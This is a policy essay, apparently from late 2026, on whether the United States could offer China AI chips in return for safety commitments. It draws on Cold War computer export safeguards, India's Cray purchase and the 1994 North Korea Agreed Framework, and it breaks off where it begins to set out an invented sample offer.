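Nvidia lobbied hard for permission to sell chips to China. Huang reportedly attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with Trump in April 2025, shortly before the H20 restrictions were imposed. The January 2026 rule followed months of further lobbying. Huang has described China as a $50 billion market and argues that American sales there serve the national interest. He accepted in remarks to lawmakers on December 1 that security required some limits, according to The Korea Times.

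Huang's critics think Nvidia puts its income first. At the Senate hearing two days later, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the senators that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently.

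One reply is that defense contractors also profited from their weapons and lobbied for them, yet those weapons could still be bargaining chips. Rockwell, which designed the B-1 bomber, spread the work over suppliers in nearly every state, so most members of Congress had constituents with a stake in it. When President Carter canceled production in 1977, critics complained that he had given up a bargaining chip without getting anything from Moscow. Development continued, and President Reagan revived the bomber in 1981.

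Rockwell made money if the United States built the B-1 bomber, whereas Nvidia makes money if the United States lifts the chip controls. Rockwell's lobbying made the B-1 more likely to go ahead without a deal, which gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, although it also made the program harder to give up. Nvidia's lobbying gives Beijing a reason to wait, since Washington may relax the controls without getting anything in return. Other companies also have influence, including some American AI developers that lobby for the controls. Still, Washington's two reversals, on the H20 and the H200, show that Beijing can get controls relaxed by waiting.

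The revenue share gives the US government a similar interest, though a small one. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise at most $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, was more worried about how the revenue share would look. He told reporters in 2025 that putting a price on security concerns signals to China and to American allies that US principles are negotiable "for the right fee".

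Nvidia's commercial interest could help to get an agreement approved. Few companies stood to earn money from the ABM or INF treaties, whereas one of the world's most valuable companies would campaign for a chips-for-cooperation offer. But the same interest could hinder enforcement if China broke the agreement. Nvidia would lose customers if Washington reimposed the control, so it would have a reason to argue that the Chinese violation was minor or unproven. Martin Marietta, by contrast, could have hoped for new orders if the INF Treaty had collapsed, so enforcement served its commercial interest.

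How hard Nvidia would fight restrictions on sales to China depends on whether it could sell the chips elsewhere. Its licensed sales to China made up only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter, and Kress told investors that orders for newer products would make up for any sales lost to the November rule on overseas data centers. While Nvidia can sell every AI chip elsewhere, it would lose little revenue by giving up the Chinese market, but it also has little reason to make older chips for a diplomatic agreement. If demand weakened, Nvidia would be more willing to supply China and more determined to stop Washington from blocking those sales.

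## Earlier supplies of technology under conditions

The United States has previously allowed rivals and wary partners to obtain sensitive technology under certain conditions. Conditions on use govern where a machine is located, who operates it and what work it does, while conditions on policy govern what the recipient government does elsewhere, such as whether it keeps building nuclear reactors.

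The limits on who may use Nvidia's H200s are conditions on use. An offer of chips in exchange for cooperation would also need conditions on policy, since China would have to test its AI models or withhold the dangerous ones whether or not they ran on American hardware. The British sale of two computers to a Soviet physics institute in 1971 and India's purchase of an American supercomputer in 1987 tested conditions on use. The Agreed Framework of 1994, in which the United States promised North Korea two reactors in return for a nuclear freeze, mainly tested conditions on policy.

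### Two British computers at Serpukhov

The Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, had run the world's largest proton accelerator since 1967 and needed computers for its research. The historian Mario Daniels describes how it got them in an essay reprinted in Bellotti, Daniels and Shin (2024), *Einblicke / Insights*. In 1970 the US government refused a license for an American machine, Control Data's CDC 6600, and then used its veto in CoCom to block two slower 1906A computers from ICL, Britain's largest computer company. The US government feared the Soviet Union would use them for nuclear weapons calculations.

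Prime Minister Edward Heath took up ICL's case with President Nixon that December. The State Department favored a sale with safeguards, the Defense Department opposed any sale, and Nixon sided with the State Department in May 1971. In July Heath told Parliament that the contract would ensure that the computers, worth more than £5 million, served only peaceful purposes. Hansard (1971) records no further detail.

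The best-documented safeguard is that ICL kept engineers at the institute. The safeguards cost the company £60,000 to £80,000 a year, or up to about 1.6 percent of the sale price. An expert panel convened by the White House had thought that secret military work would be worthwhile only if it used about a quarter of the computers' capacity for at least two years. The panel thought foreign specialists at the institute would probably notice that much missing time, but accepted that they might miss smaller diversions. Its reasoning assumed that the physicists had enough work of their own to keep the computers busy.

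Moscow accepted the safeguards without protest, although it did not admit foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986. Daniels attributes this acceptance to its need for the technology. It probably also helped that the inspectors were the supplier's engineers, whom buyers of large computers wanted nearby for repairs. The National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) describes Cold War controls as relying very little on Soviet cooperation. The computer safeguards were an exception because the engineers needed permission to enter Soviet institutes.

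Washington asked for nothing beyond the safeguards. In May, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about the decision. Kissinger had just learned that the government had already made it, and he "at least wanted to get some political credit", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dobrynin replied that the computer would have great symbolic significance. They then discussed Berlin and Vietnam, but Kissinger did not make the sale depend on either.

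### What the safeguards could catch

In March 1974 Kissinger signed a memorandum that made the Serpukhov arrangement general policy. Its text appears in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). The memorandum raised the limit on computers that communist countries could buy fairly easily from a processing data rate of 8 million bits a second to 32 million, and required case-by-case review above the new limit. Buyers had to give the seller's representatives free access. The representatives would visit every month, or every quarter for smaller machines, to confirm that the computer had not been moved and was doing the approved work, and the seller would report to the licensing authorities.

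In practice the safeguards often went further. Some contracts required a record of every computation, which went to the local American embassy for intelligence analysts to study. Others limited the stock of spare parts. Large computers of the period broke down often, so the West could slowly disable one by withholding parts. Suppliers of AI chips have less leverage of this kind.

The Soviet travel agency Intourist's request for two IBM computers to handle reservations was a harder case. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, forwarded an interagency study of the request in his *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975). The study considered disabling the floating-point arithmetic that weapons calculations need, but every such modification would have been either too expensive for IBM or too easy for Soviet engineers to reverse. The study found that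 safeguards could be reasonably effective at deterring and detecting significant military use, particularly if IBM supplied 24 disk drives instead of 48.

The study found no safeguard against the KGB, however. The KGB already received a daily list of arriving tourists, and the new system would help it follow them even while booking their hotels as Intourist had promised. An inspector can recognize a missile calculation but can't tell which hotel reservations interest the KGB. Conditions on AI chips would face the same difficulty, because AI models have the dual uses that Goldsmith described.

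Washington refused the original Intourist system in September 1975 and licensed a smaller one a year later. By then it had also approved an IBM computer for the Kama River truck plant. Even if the plant used the computer only to make trucks, the condition on its use did not cover the trucks themselves, and some of them carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan. The Carter administration responded in 1980 by cutting off spare parts for the computer.

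The safeguards were not enough for the Cyber 76, which Control Data wanted to sell to the Soviet weather service. Its processing data rate of 723.5 million bits a second was more than 16 times that of the Kama computer. Control Data offered to station two employees in Moscow, give the machine a unique operating system that only they could restart, and monitor it from the United States. A panel of 26 government experts rejected the plan. They argued that the Soviet Union could divert the computer for a tenth of a second at a time without any safeguard detecting it, and that these bursts would add up to important military work.

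Control Data replied that ten hours of secret computing a month is 36,000 seconds, or 360,000 bursts, so the Soviet operators would have to hide 12,000 bursts every day. The company also said that nuclear work for the US government took the equivalent of 450 hours on a Cyber 76, which would take almost four years at ten hours a month.

The company was right that the bursts were a weak reason for refusal. But the old method of judging risk by share of capacity no longer worked either, because a share that was harmless on one machine could be dangerous on a faster one. A quarter of a Cyber 76 was four times as powerful as the whole Kama computer, and would have supplied the 450 hours in two and a half months. The Commerce Department denied the license in June 1977.

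By then critics had turned against safeguards altogether. An influential 1976 Defense Department report, by a panel under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, pointed out that the seller was responsible for reporting violations by its own customer and so had a reason to stay silent. The panel also worried that Soviet programmers would gain knowledge from using advanced computers, which a later cutoff could not take away.

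Yet Daniels finds that even Bucy's report acknowledged no Soviet breach, and Control Data told Congress in 1977 that there had never been one. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the companies that would have reported a breach wanted more sales. No one could tell, either, whether a Western computer at a physics institute freed a Soviet one for weapons work. Chinese companies could likewise run commercial models on Nvidia's chips and leave more of Huawei's chips for the army, without breaking a condition on use.

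Good conduct at the approved sites also revealed little about Soviet policy, because Moscow could respect the contract for one computer while trying to obtain others illegally. In December 1976 a White House official asked the CIA to do more against covert Soviet purchases of embargoed technology. A background paper in the CIA file reports that most compliance cases involved electronic equipment, and that nearly 80 percent revealed illegal activity in Western Europe.

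The future of the sales depended more on politics than on the buyers' conduct. In October 1976 Washington approved a Control Data computer for China although the terms did not meet its own safeguards rules, partly because the Secretary of State considered the sale good foreign policy. Large sales to the Soviet Union stopped by the end of the 1970s as détente collapsed, so even a Soviet institute that had kept every promise about its computer could lose the chance to buy another.

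### India's smaller Cray

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A powerful machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones needed more than 150 hours. American officials worried that India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, would use the computer for weapons or let the Soviet Union examine it.

After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports a widespread belief that Washington had stopped insisting on American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. India could also cite a Japanese alternative. It had less success in choosing the machine. N. Seshagiri, who led computer development for the Indian government, said India would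 not pull an old model out of the "garbage pit", but the United States would sell only the one-processor Cray XMP-14, not the two-processor XMP-24.

In November 1987 a minister defended the XMP-14 in parliament, saying it met India's needs and used the same technology and identical processors, according to Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987). He added that the two governments would consult regularly so that later exports reflected technical progress and India's growing capability. India therefore accepted a small machine partly in the hope of getting better ones later.

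The Cray went to the national weather forecasting center in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994. The United States barred its use in space and nuclear research. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* mentions no breach of these terms. The center also had plenty of legitimate work for the machine and, like the Serpukhov physicists, would have lost something by giving it up.

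Meanwhile, India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build its own supercomputer. C-DAC's PARAM 8000 appeared in 1991. It linked many transputers, British-made processors that anyone could buy, instead of copying Cray's fast custom processors. By the mid-1990s, C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines, four of them abroad.

The American refusal probably brought PARAM forward and made it more ambitious, and Indians often describe the computer as a product of that refusal. The timing fits, and the refusal helped C-DAC win political support for a three-year crash program. But India might well have built something similar without it. The National Aerospace Laboratories had started its Flosolver parallel computer project in 1986, while the Cray negotiations were still under way, and Rajiv Gandhi's government was promoting domestic electronics in any case.

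The conditions on use had a clearer effect. India could not use the Cray for nuclear or defense research, so the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defense laboratory developed their own computers for that work. Selling India the larger XMP-24 on the same terms would not have changed their position. A restriction can thus keep weapons scientists from using a foreign machine while giving them a reason to build their own.

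PARAM did not end India's interest in American computers. Engineers transferred a weather program to it from the Cray, with disputed results. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the transfer at C-DAC before joining a company that sold Crays, said PARAM had not given exact results or run stably. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute. When Washington relaxed its embargo, the weather center reportedly planned to buy a more advanced Cray, and even the Bhabha Centre wanted one for high-speed jobs.

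C.K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own computers once they had imported ones, and that Washington would then refuse them the latest models again. Jensen Huang made a similar prediction about Chinese chips, but saw it as a reason to sell. India's experience partly supports both men, because its domestic computers were good enough for some users while others were ready to return to the American supplier. However, PARAM's builders could buy their processors freely, whereas Huawei also has to work around controls on memory and chipmaking equipment.

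Later American sales to India show how conditions on use can fail because of the seller. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998), an opinion article that argues for stricter controls, describes an IBM supercomputer at the Indian Institute of Science, which did missile research. IBM installed the machine under license in 1994, when it performed 1.4 billion operations a second. In 1997 the company upgraded it twice, to 5.8 billion, without getting a new license, although the licensing threshold was 2 billion. IBM said it had no indication that the institute had used the machine for anything but university research.

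The article appeared a month after India tested five nuclear devices. The tests did not break the terms of the Cray sale, because those terms restricted only the computer, not India's nuclear policy.

### Reactors for a nuclear freeze

The Agreed Framework was meant to change North Korea's nuclear policy. In 1993 the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site before former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and helped restart negotiations.

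Under the agreement signed in Geneva on October 21, 1994, North Korea would freeze the reactor and its plant for separating plutonium, stop building two larger reactors, and store the fuel rods under inspection. In return, the United States would arrange the supply of two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but diverting it secretly is harder. Until the first new reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it said it was giving up.

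| Step | Schedule in the agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium facilities | Within one month | Inspectors confirmed the freeze in November 1994 |
| United States arranges fuel oil | First delivery within three months, later 500,000 tons a year | Deliveries continued until November 2002, often late |
| The parties conclude a supply contract for the reactors | Best efforts within six months | They signed it in December 1995 |
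| North Korea accounts fully for its past nuclear work | Before it receives key nuclear components | It never did |
| Consortium completes the reactors | Target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| Both governments open liaison offices | After they settle technical issues | Neither opened one |

The steps were ordered so that if either side stopped complying, the other would not yet have given up everything. North Korea stopped its program at once but did not have to dismantle it until the new reactors were finished. The United States supplied oil in small shipments and withheld the nuclear components until inspectors could establish how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994.

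North Korea was allowed to burn the oil only for heating and electricity. After it sent some of an early shipment to industry, the two sides agreed on monitoring, and technicians installed meters at the power stations. This dispute caused little lasting trouble, but it was much harder to settle whether North Korea was pursuing nuclear weapons somewhere else. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that there was a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors gained access the next year, after negotiations accompanied by a large shipment of food aid, and found empty tunnels.

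The United States intended other countries to pay for the reactors. In March 1995 it founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan, and the European Union joined later. South Korea agreed to cover about 70 percent of the estimated $4.6 billion cost and Japan $1 billion, while the United States took responsibility for the oil. A South Korean utility would build the reactors to a South Korean design, which North Korea at first rejected.

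Dividing the project among several governments made it affordable but gave each of them a chance to delay it. South Korea suspended work after a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground on its coast in 1996. Japan withheld cooperation for some weeks after North Korea fired a rocket over its territory in 1998. Neither incident ended the freeze, but voters were unlikely to consider the reactors separately from such incidents. Companies had concerns too, and General Electric declined to supply turbines because it feared liability for an accident.

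Washington was also slow to carry out its side of the agreement. Republicans opposed to it won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and the administration struggled every year to find money for the oil. The agreement also called for lower barriers to trade within three months, but the main easing of sanctions did not take effect until 2000.

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly confronted North Korean officials with evidence that they were secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Americans present said the North Koreans admitted it, but Pyongyang later denied having done so. KEDO stopped the oil shipments starting in December, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2006 North Korea tested its first nuclear device, and KEDO abandoned the reactors,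 which were about a third complete.

The Bush administration blamed North Korean cheating. The agreement listed only the plutonium facilities to be frozen, but it also committed Pyongyang to take steps to implement an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf later wrote that the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, had supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Even with the reactors late, buying centrifuges was hard to reconcile with the agreement.

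On the rival account, the United States was the first to fall short on its commitments, and then abandoned a freeze that was working. North Korea had waited years for reactors, trade and diplomatic relations when President Bush called it part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the agreement. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory who repeatedly visited Yongbyon, has argued that Washington should have confronted North Korea over enrichment while keeping the plutonium under seal.

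Both accounts are partly right. American delays gave North Korea a grievance and perhaps a reason to keep a second option, but its dealings with Khan's network probably began in the 1990s, well before Bush took office. Hecker is more persuasive about the response. In 2002 American intelligence thought an enrichment plant might be ready by the middle of the decade, and officials later said they were less sure how far the program had advanced. The fuel rods, by contrast, already contained plutonium that North Korea could separate within months, and it did so after the inspectors left.

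North Korea kept its known plutonium facilities shut for eight years, which inspectors could verify, but it broke the policy condition at sites they did not know about. A promise by China to test its dangerous AI models could fail in the same way if inspectors saw careful tests at the companies they visited while another laboratory secretly trained a model.

The freeze also had a benefit that outlasted the agreement. American intelligence had estimated that the two larger reactors could eventually produce about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. Construction never resumed in earnest after 2002 because the unfinished buildings had decayed too badly. North Korea had burned the oil and received no reactor. A country that received AI chips, by contrast, would still have them after a deal broke down.

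## What a credible chips-for-cooperation offer would contain

Because China would keep any AI chips it bought, an offer would have to release its benefits slowly enough that China always stood to lose more by ending its cooperation than it had already received. China would also need a reason to believe that continued cooperation would bring the next installment.

### The terms and the failures they prevent

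Earlier deals suggest seven terms.

| Term | What goes wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A product China still wants | Beijing turns it down or gives nothing for it | Nvidia's H20 sales after July 2025 |
| A named Chinese undertaking that outsiders can check | The governments argue about whether China complied | The Shenzhen understanding on military AI |
| Release in tranches | The buyer keeps the whole benefit after relations collapse | The ball-bearing machines Moscow bought during détente |
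| A list of controls not for sale | Beijing tests every control to see if it is negotiable | The H20, which Washington ruled out of the bargaining a month before releasing it |
| Allied consent | Allies block the delivery or stop enforcing their own controls | CoCom members' unapproved sales in the 1970s |
| Binding terms for sellers | Licensed products never arrive | Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments in November 2026 |
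| Assurance against arbitrary reimposition | The target complies and loses the benefit anyway | The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 |

Some of these terms conflict. A long list of non-negotiable controls reassures the Dutch and the Japanese but leaves less on offer that China wants. Binding terms for sellers make delivery more certain but also harder to stop.

China's commitment is the hardest term to write. The Shenzhen understanding rules out autonomous AI "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But neither government has defined such actions, and it is hard to see how American observers could detect a breach.

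A duty to report AI accidents is only slightly easier to check. If China didn't report an accident, Washington would know only if it heard about it some other way. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposes in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) would show what Chinese officials know about testing, but not whether Chinese companies use it. A commitment to withhold the weights of a dangerous model is much easier to check, because anyone could see if they were published.

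### Why Beijing would need assurance

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, studies why threats fail even when the target believes them. Strong states get their way only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of his book. He argues that targets often resist because they expect punishment whether or not they comply.

In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, Pauly writes that a government has to convince its target both that it will punish defiance and that it will hold back if the target gives way. He calls the conflict between these the assurance dilemma, because steps that make the threat more convincing can make the promise less so. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear program as an example of assurance working. The example also shows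 that assurance may not last, since President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

In most of Pauly's cases, a country is told to give up nuclear weapons or face sanctions or attack. A chips-for-cooperation offer is friendlier, but Beijing would have the same doubt about whether its conduct mattered. McGuire's plan to close every loophole and keep as large a lead as possible would clearly show that the United States can hurt Chinese AI, but it would also suggest that the United States intends to do so whatever China does about safety.

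*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a government's threats more believable but its assurances less so, while a reputation for restraint makes its assurances more believable. Both factors weaken Washington's assurances, because it has great power over the supply of AI chips and a poor reputation for restraint in Beijing, where officials say that the November rule on overseas data centers broke an understanding between the two presidents. Trump reassured Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has about two years left in office. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

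An offer could provide some of this through procedure. Washington could agree to reimpose a control only after issuing a written finding that China had broken a specific promise, with the evidence attached, and giving China time to reply. A president determined to end the deal could still do so, but it would be obvious, including to other governments, that he had ended it for a reason other than a broken promise.

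### Selling chips, renting them out or selling the machines

Washington could offer three kinds of access, which differ in how much China wants them and in what happens if the deal fails.

| Form of access | Value to China | After a breakdown | What Washington can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale of AI chips | High for current chips, falling for the H200 | China keeps the chips for years | How many arrived and perhaps where they are |
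| Rented cloud access | High for companies, lower for a government that wants independence | The provider can end access at once, but trained models remain | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses |
| Chipmaking equipment | Probably the highest in the long run, because it raises China's own output | China keeps the machines, but suppliers can withhold parts and repairs | Where the largest machines are, but not who uses the chips they make |

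Rented access is the easiest to reverse and to supervise. A cloud provider has to know how many chips each customer has reserved, and for how long, to bill them. Training a large model keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, while answering users' questions uses chips at a rate that varies with the time of day. A provider can therefore roughly infer what a customer is doing without reading its data, although a customer that splits its work among several providers is harder to follow.

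Beijing has reasons to dislike renting, since the chips and the Chinese data and models on them stay within reach of American law. But Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale until November, and the Tencent president's complaint about the new rule suggests they would like to continue.

Chipmaking equipment is the least suitable thing to offer. Selling it would require Dutch and Japanese consent, and a scanner that prints circuits for ten years would give China a steady supply of chips that the United States could not take back. Servicing is a partial exception, because even under the softened MATCH Act a president could license repairs for a few months at a time.

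### What location verification can show

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets each chip prove its identity. To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there.

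*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and cheap. It estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chips' internal software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. An owner can hide a chip's location by slowing its replies, and a well-equipped owner may be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The method also works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it would not have located the H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

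Nvidia's industry association told Congress in March that the tracking requirements under discussion were untested and "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors one of the bills, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. Foster admits that Nvidia never put this in writing. Eastland reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud providers outside the United States would have to install its location software, which makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking cannot work.

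Inspectors can also visit, but what they learn depends on what they are shown. US prosecutors allege that the men accused of smuggling Super Micro Computer servers filled a site with non-working replicas that had copied serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. A modest number of random requests could reveal even a small diversion. If an owner had diverted 2 percent of its chips and could not get them back in time, 100 requests would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of exposing at least one missing chip.

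These methods are meant to detect chips that have reached China illegally. If Washington allowed sales to China, it would need to know which building the chips were in, and timing is too imprecise for that. A chip that replies to a server within one millisecond could still be anywhere within 100 kilometers of it. A circle of that size around central Beijing includes the offices of internet companies and the army's research institutes. The server would also have to be in or near China, and Chinese regulators called in Nvidia last year over the mere suggestion of trackers.

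Knowing a chip's location does not reveal its user. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department licensed 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The US government knew who these buyers were, but its departments still disagreed about whether they were civilian.

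It is harder still to know what the user is doing. The same chip can run video recommendations in the morning and train an untested model at night without being moved. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known business as a weak check on use, and auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply as a moderately effective one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls are designed as if use could be verified after a sale, but do not provide a way to verify it.

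Tracking American chips would also reveal nothing about the rest of China's compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking existing chips now, because many have no built-in way to report their location. Washington cannot track Huawei's chips without Beijing's help. If China promised to test every powerful model, a company could still train an untested one on Huawei's Ascend chips while location verification confirmed that the American chips were where they should be.

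### What the later tranches are worth

Releasing access in tranches gives Beijing a reason to comply only if it still wants the later ones. Suppose China receives one tranche a year and the first is worth V. Each tranche is worth a fraction d less than the one before, because Chinese substitutes are improving. Beijing also discounts the future, so a benefit a year away is worth only δ times the same benefit today.

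The next tranche is then worth δ(1−d)V today, the one after it δ²(1−d)²V, and so on. The future tranches together are worth

V × δ(1−d) / (1 − δ(1−d)).

Beijing has a reason to keep its promise as long as this sum exceeds what it would gain by breaking it. The table shows the sum for δ = 0.9, in multiples of the first tranche.

| Yearly loss of value (d) | At the start | After three years | At the start, with a 30% yearly risk that Washington cancels |
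|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Suppose Beijing could gain the equivalent of two tranches by letting a company publish a forbidden model. It would have reason to keep the deal for about seven years if the tranches lose 10 percent of their value a year, but only until it receives the first tranche if they lose 40 percent.

Rapid substitution therefore weakens the incentive from the start, and the incentive keeps shrinking afterwards. The higher rate is plausible. If the supply China would have without a deal grows by 60 percent a year, as in the earlier example, a fixed offer loses 37.5 percent of its relative value each year. Washington could offset this loss by making each tranche 60 percent larger than the last, but that would raise the future tranches to nine times the first and give China much more compute.

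The last column quantifies Pauly's argument. If Beijing sees a 30 percent chance each year that Washington will cancel regardless of what China does, it values each later year at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the one before. With that risk, an offer that loses value slowly is worth hardly more to Beijing than one that loses value quickly but that Washington is sure to honor. A more reliable promise can encourage compliance as much as better chips can, without giving China extra compute.

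Smaller, more frequent tranches would only modestly strengthen China's incentive to cooperate. At d = 0.4, future quarterly deliveries would be worth six times the current one, but each would be only a quarter the size of a yearly tranche. Together, the future deliveries would be worth about 1.5 yearly tranches, compared with 1.2 under yearly delivery. The main benefit of smaller tranches is that Washington would lose less if China cheated.

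### "Chips for Peace" and who it was for

The best-known proposal to tie chips to safety is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title echoes Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. It describes a group of countries that would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems to a common safety standard, sharing the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous systems from nonmembers. Export controls on chips and cloud computing would help enforce the last commitment, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to both.

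Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a plan with the United States and its democratic allies at its core, because together they could shut others out of the supply chain. He did not write it as an offer to China, and he expected much of the shared benefit to go to poorer countries. He left open whether only democracies could join, but warned that the plan would be much weaker without China if China built its own chip industry.

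For Beijing, joining a club its rival had founded would be different from making a trade. O'Keefe's arrangement would work best while outsiders could not make good chips themselves, so China would have less reason to join once it could make its own, which is when the club would most need it as a member. He also saw a risk that members would take the benefits and leave. His list of possible benefits includes subsidized use of finished models and dedicated computing capacity for running them, both of which the provider can withdraw more easily than hardware.

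*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead staged negotiations toward a ban on training AI above a set threshold, with monitoring of how chips are made and used. This plan for mutual limits is closer to the ABM Treaty than to a sale. Of the proposals so far, Mallaby's comes closest to offering China chips in return for safety commitments, but he has not worked out the quantities or the conditions.

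### Congress and the president's promise

A president might soon need permission to make such an offer. Eastland reports that the defense bill due to include the MATCH Act would also contain the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

The AI Overwatch Act began as a way for Congress to review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That version set two performance thresholds for chips. Exporters would need a license for chips above the lower threshold, and Congress could block the license with a joint resolution. Selling chips above the higher threshold to China would be illegal. The bill would also have revoked existing licenses until the administration produced a strategy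 for AI exports, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*.

The ban would restrict a president far more than the review would. A president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

Eastland reports that the ban would cover Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, until mid-2028, but Lau and colleagues describe a revised text from November that makes it permanent. Both say the act would also limit remote access from China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill in January, arguing that it would tie the president's hands. By November the White House was suggesting language on overseas data centers, though it had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls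 in defense bill* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would help an offer more than hinder it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips carry some means of detecting diversion. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. This matters because an owner who knows the date of an audit can return diverted chips beforehand.

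A president cannot bind Congress. In 1972 the Nixon administration promised to seek normal tariff rates for the Soviet Union, and Moscow agreed in return to repay part of its wartime debt. Congress then made the lower tariffs depend on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975 and withheld most of the repayments.

The president cannot bind his successor either. When 47 Republican senators warned Iran in 2015 that the next president could revoke the nuclear agreement "with the stroke of a pen", they were right about American law. A treaty is harder to make, since it needs two-thirds of the Senate, but not much harder to leave. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty and Trump from the INF Treaty without asking the Senate. The INF Treaty had already delivered most of what it promised by then, since its missiles had been destroyed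 almost thirty years earlier, but a promise of yearly access to chips has to be kept every year.

An act of Congress authorizing the deal would last longer, because a later president would have to follow it until Congress changed it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, and both parties have just campaigned for tighter controls. The safest course is to promise only what the current president can deliver and to end the deal before he leaves office.

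### One possible offer

The following terms are invented, but they fit the law and the market as they stood in early December 2026.

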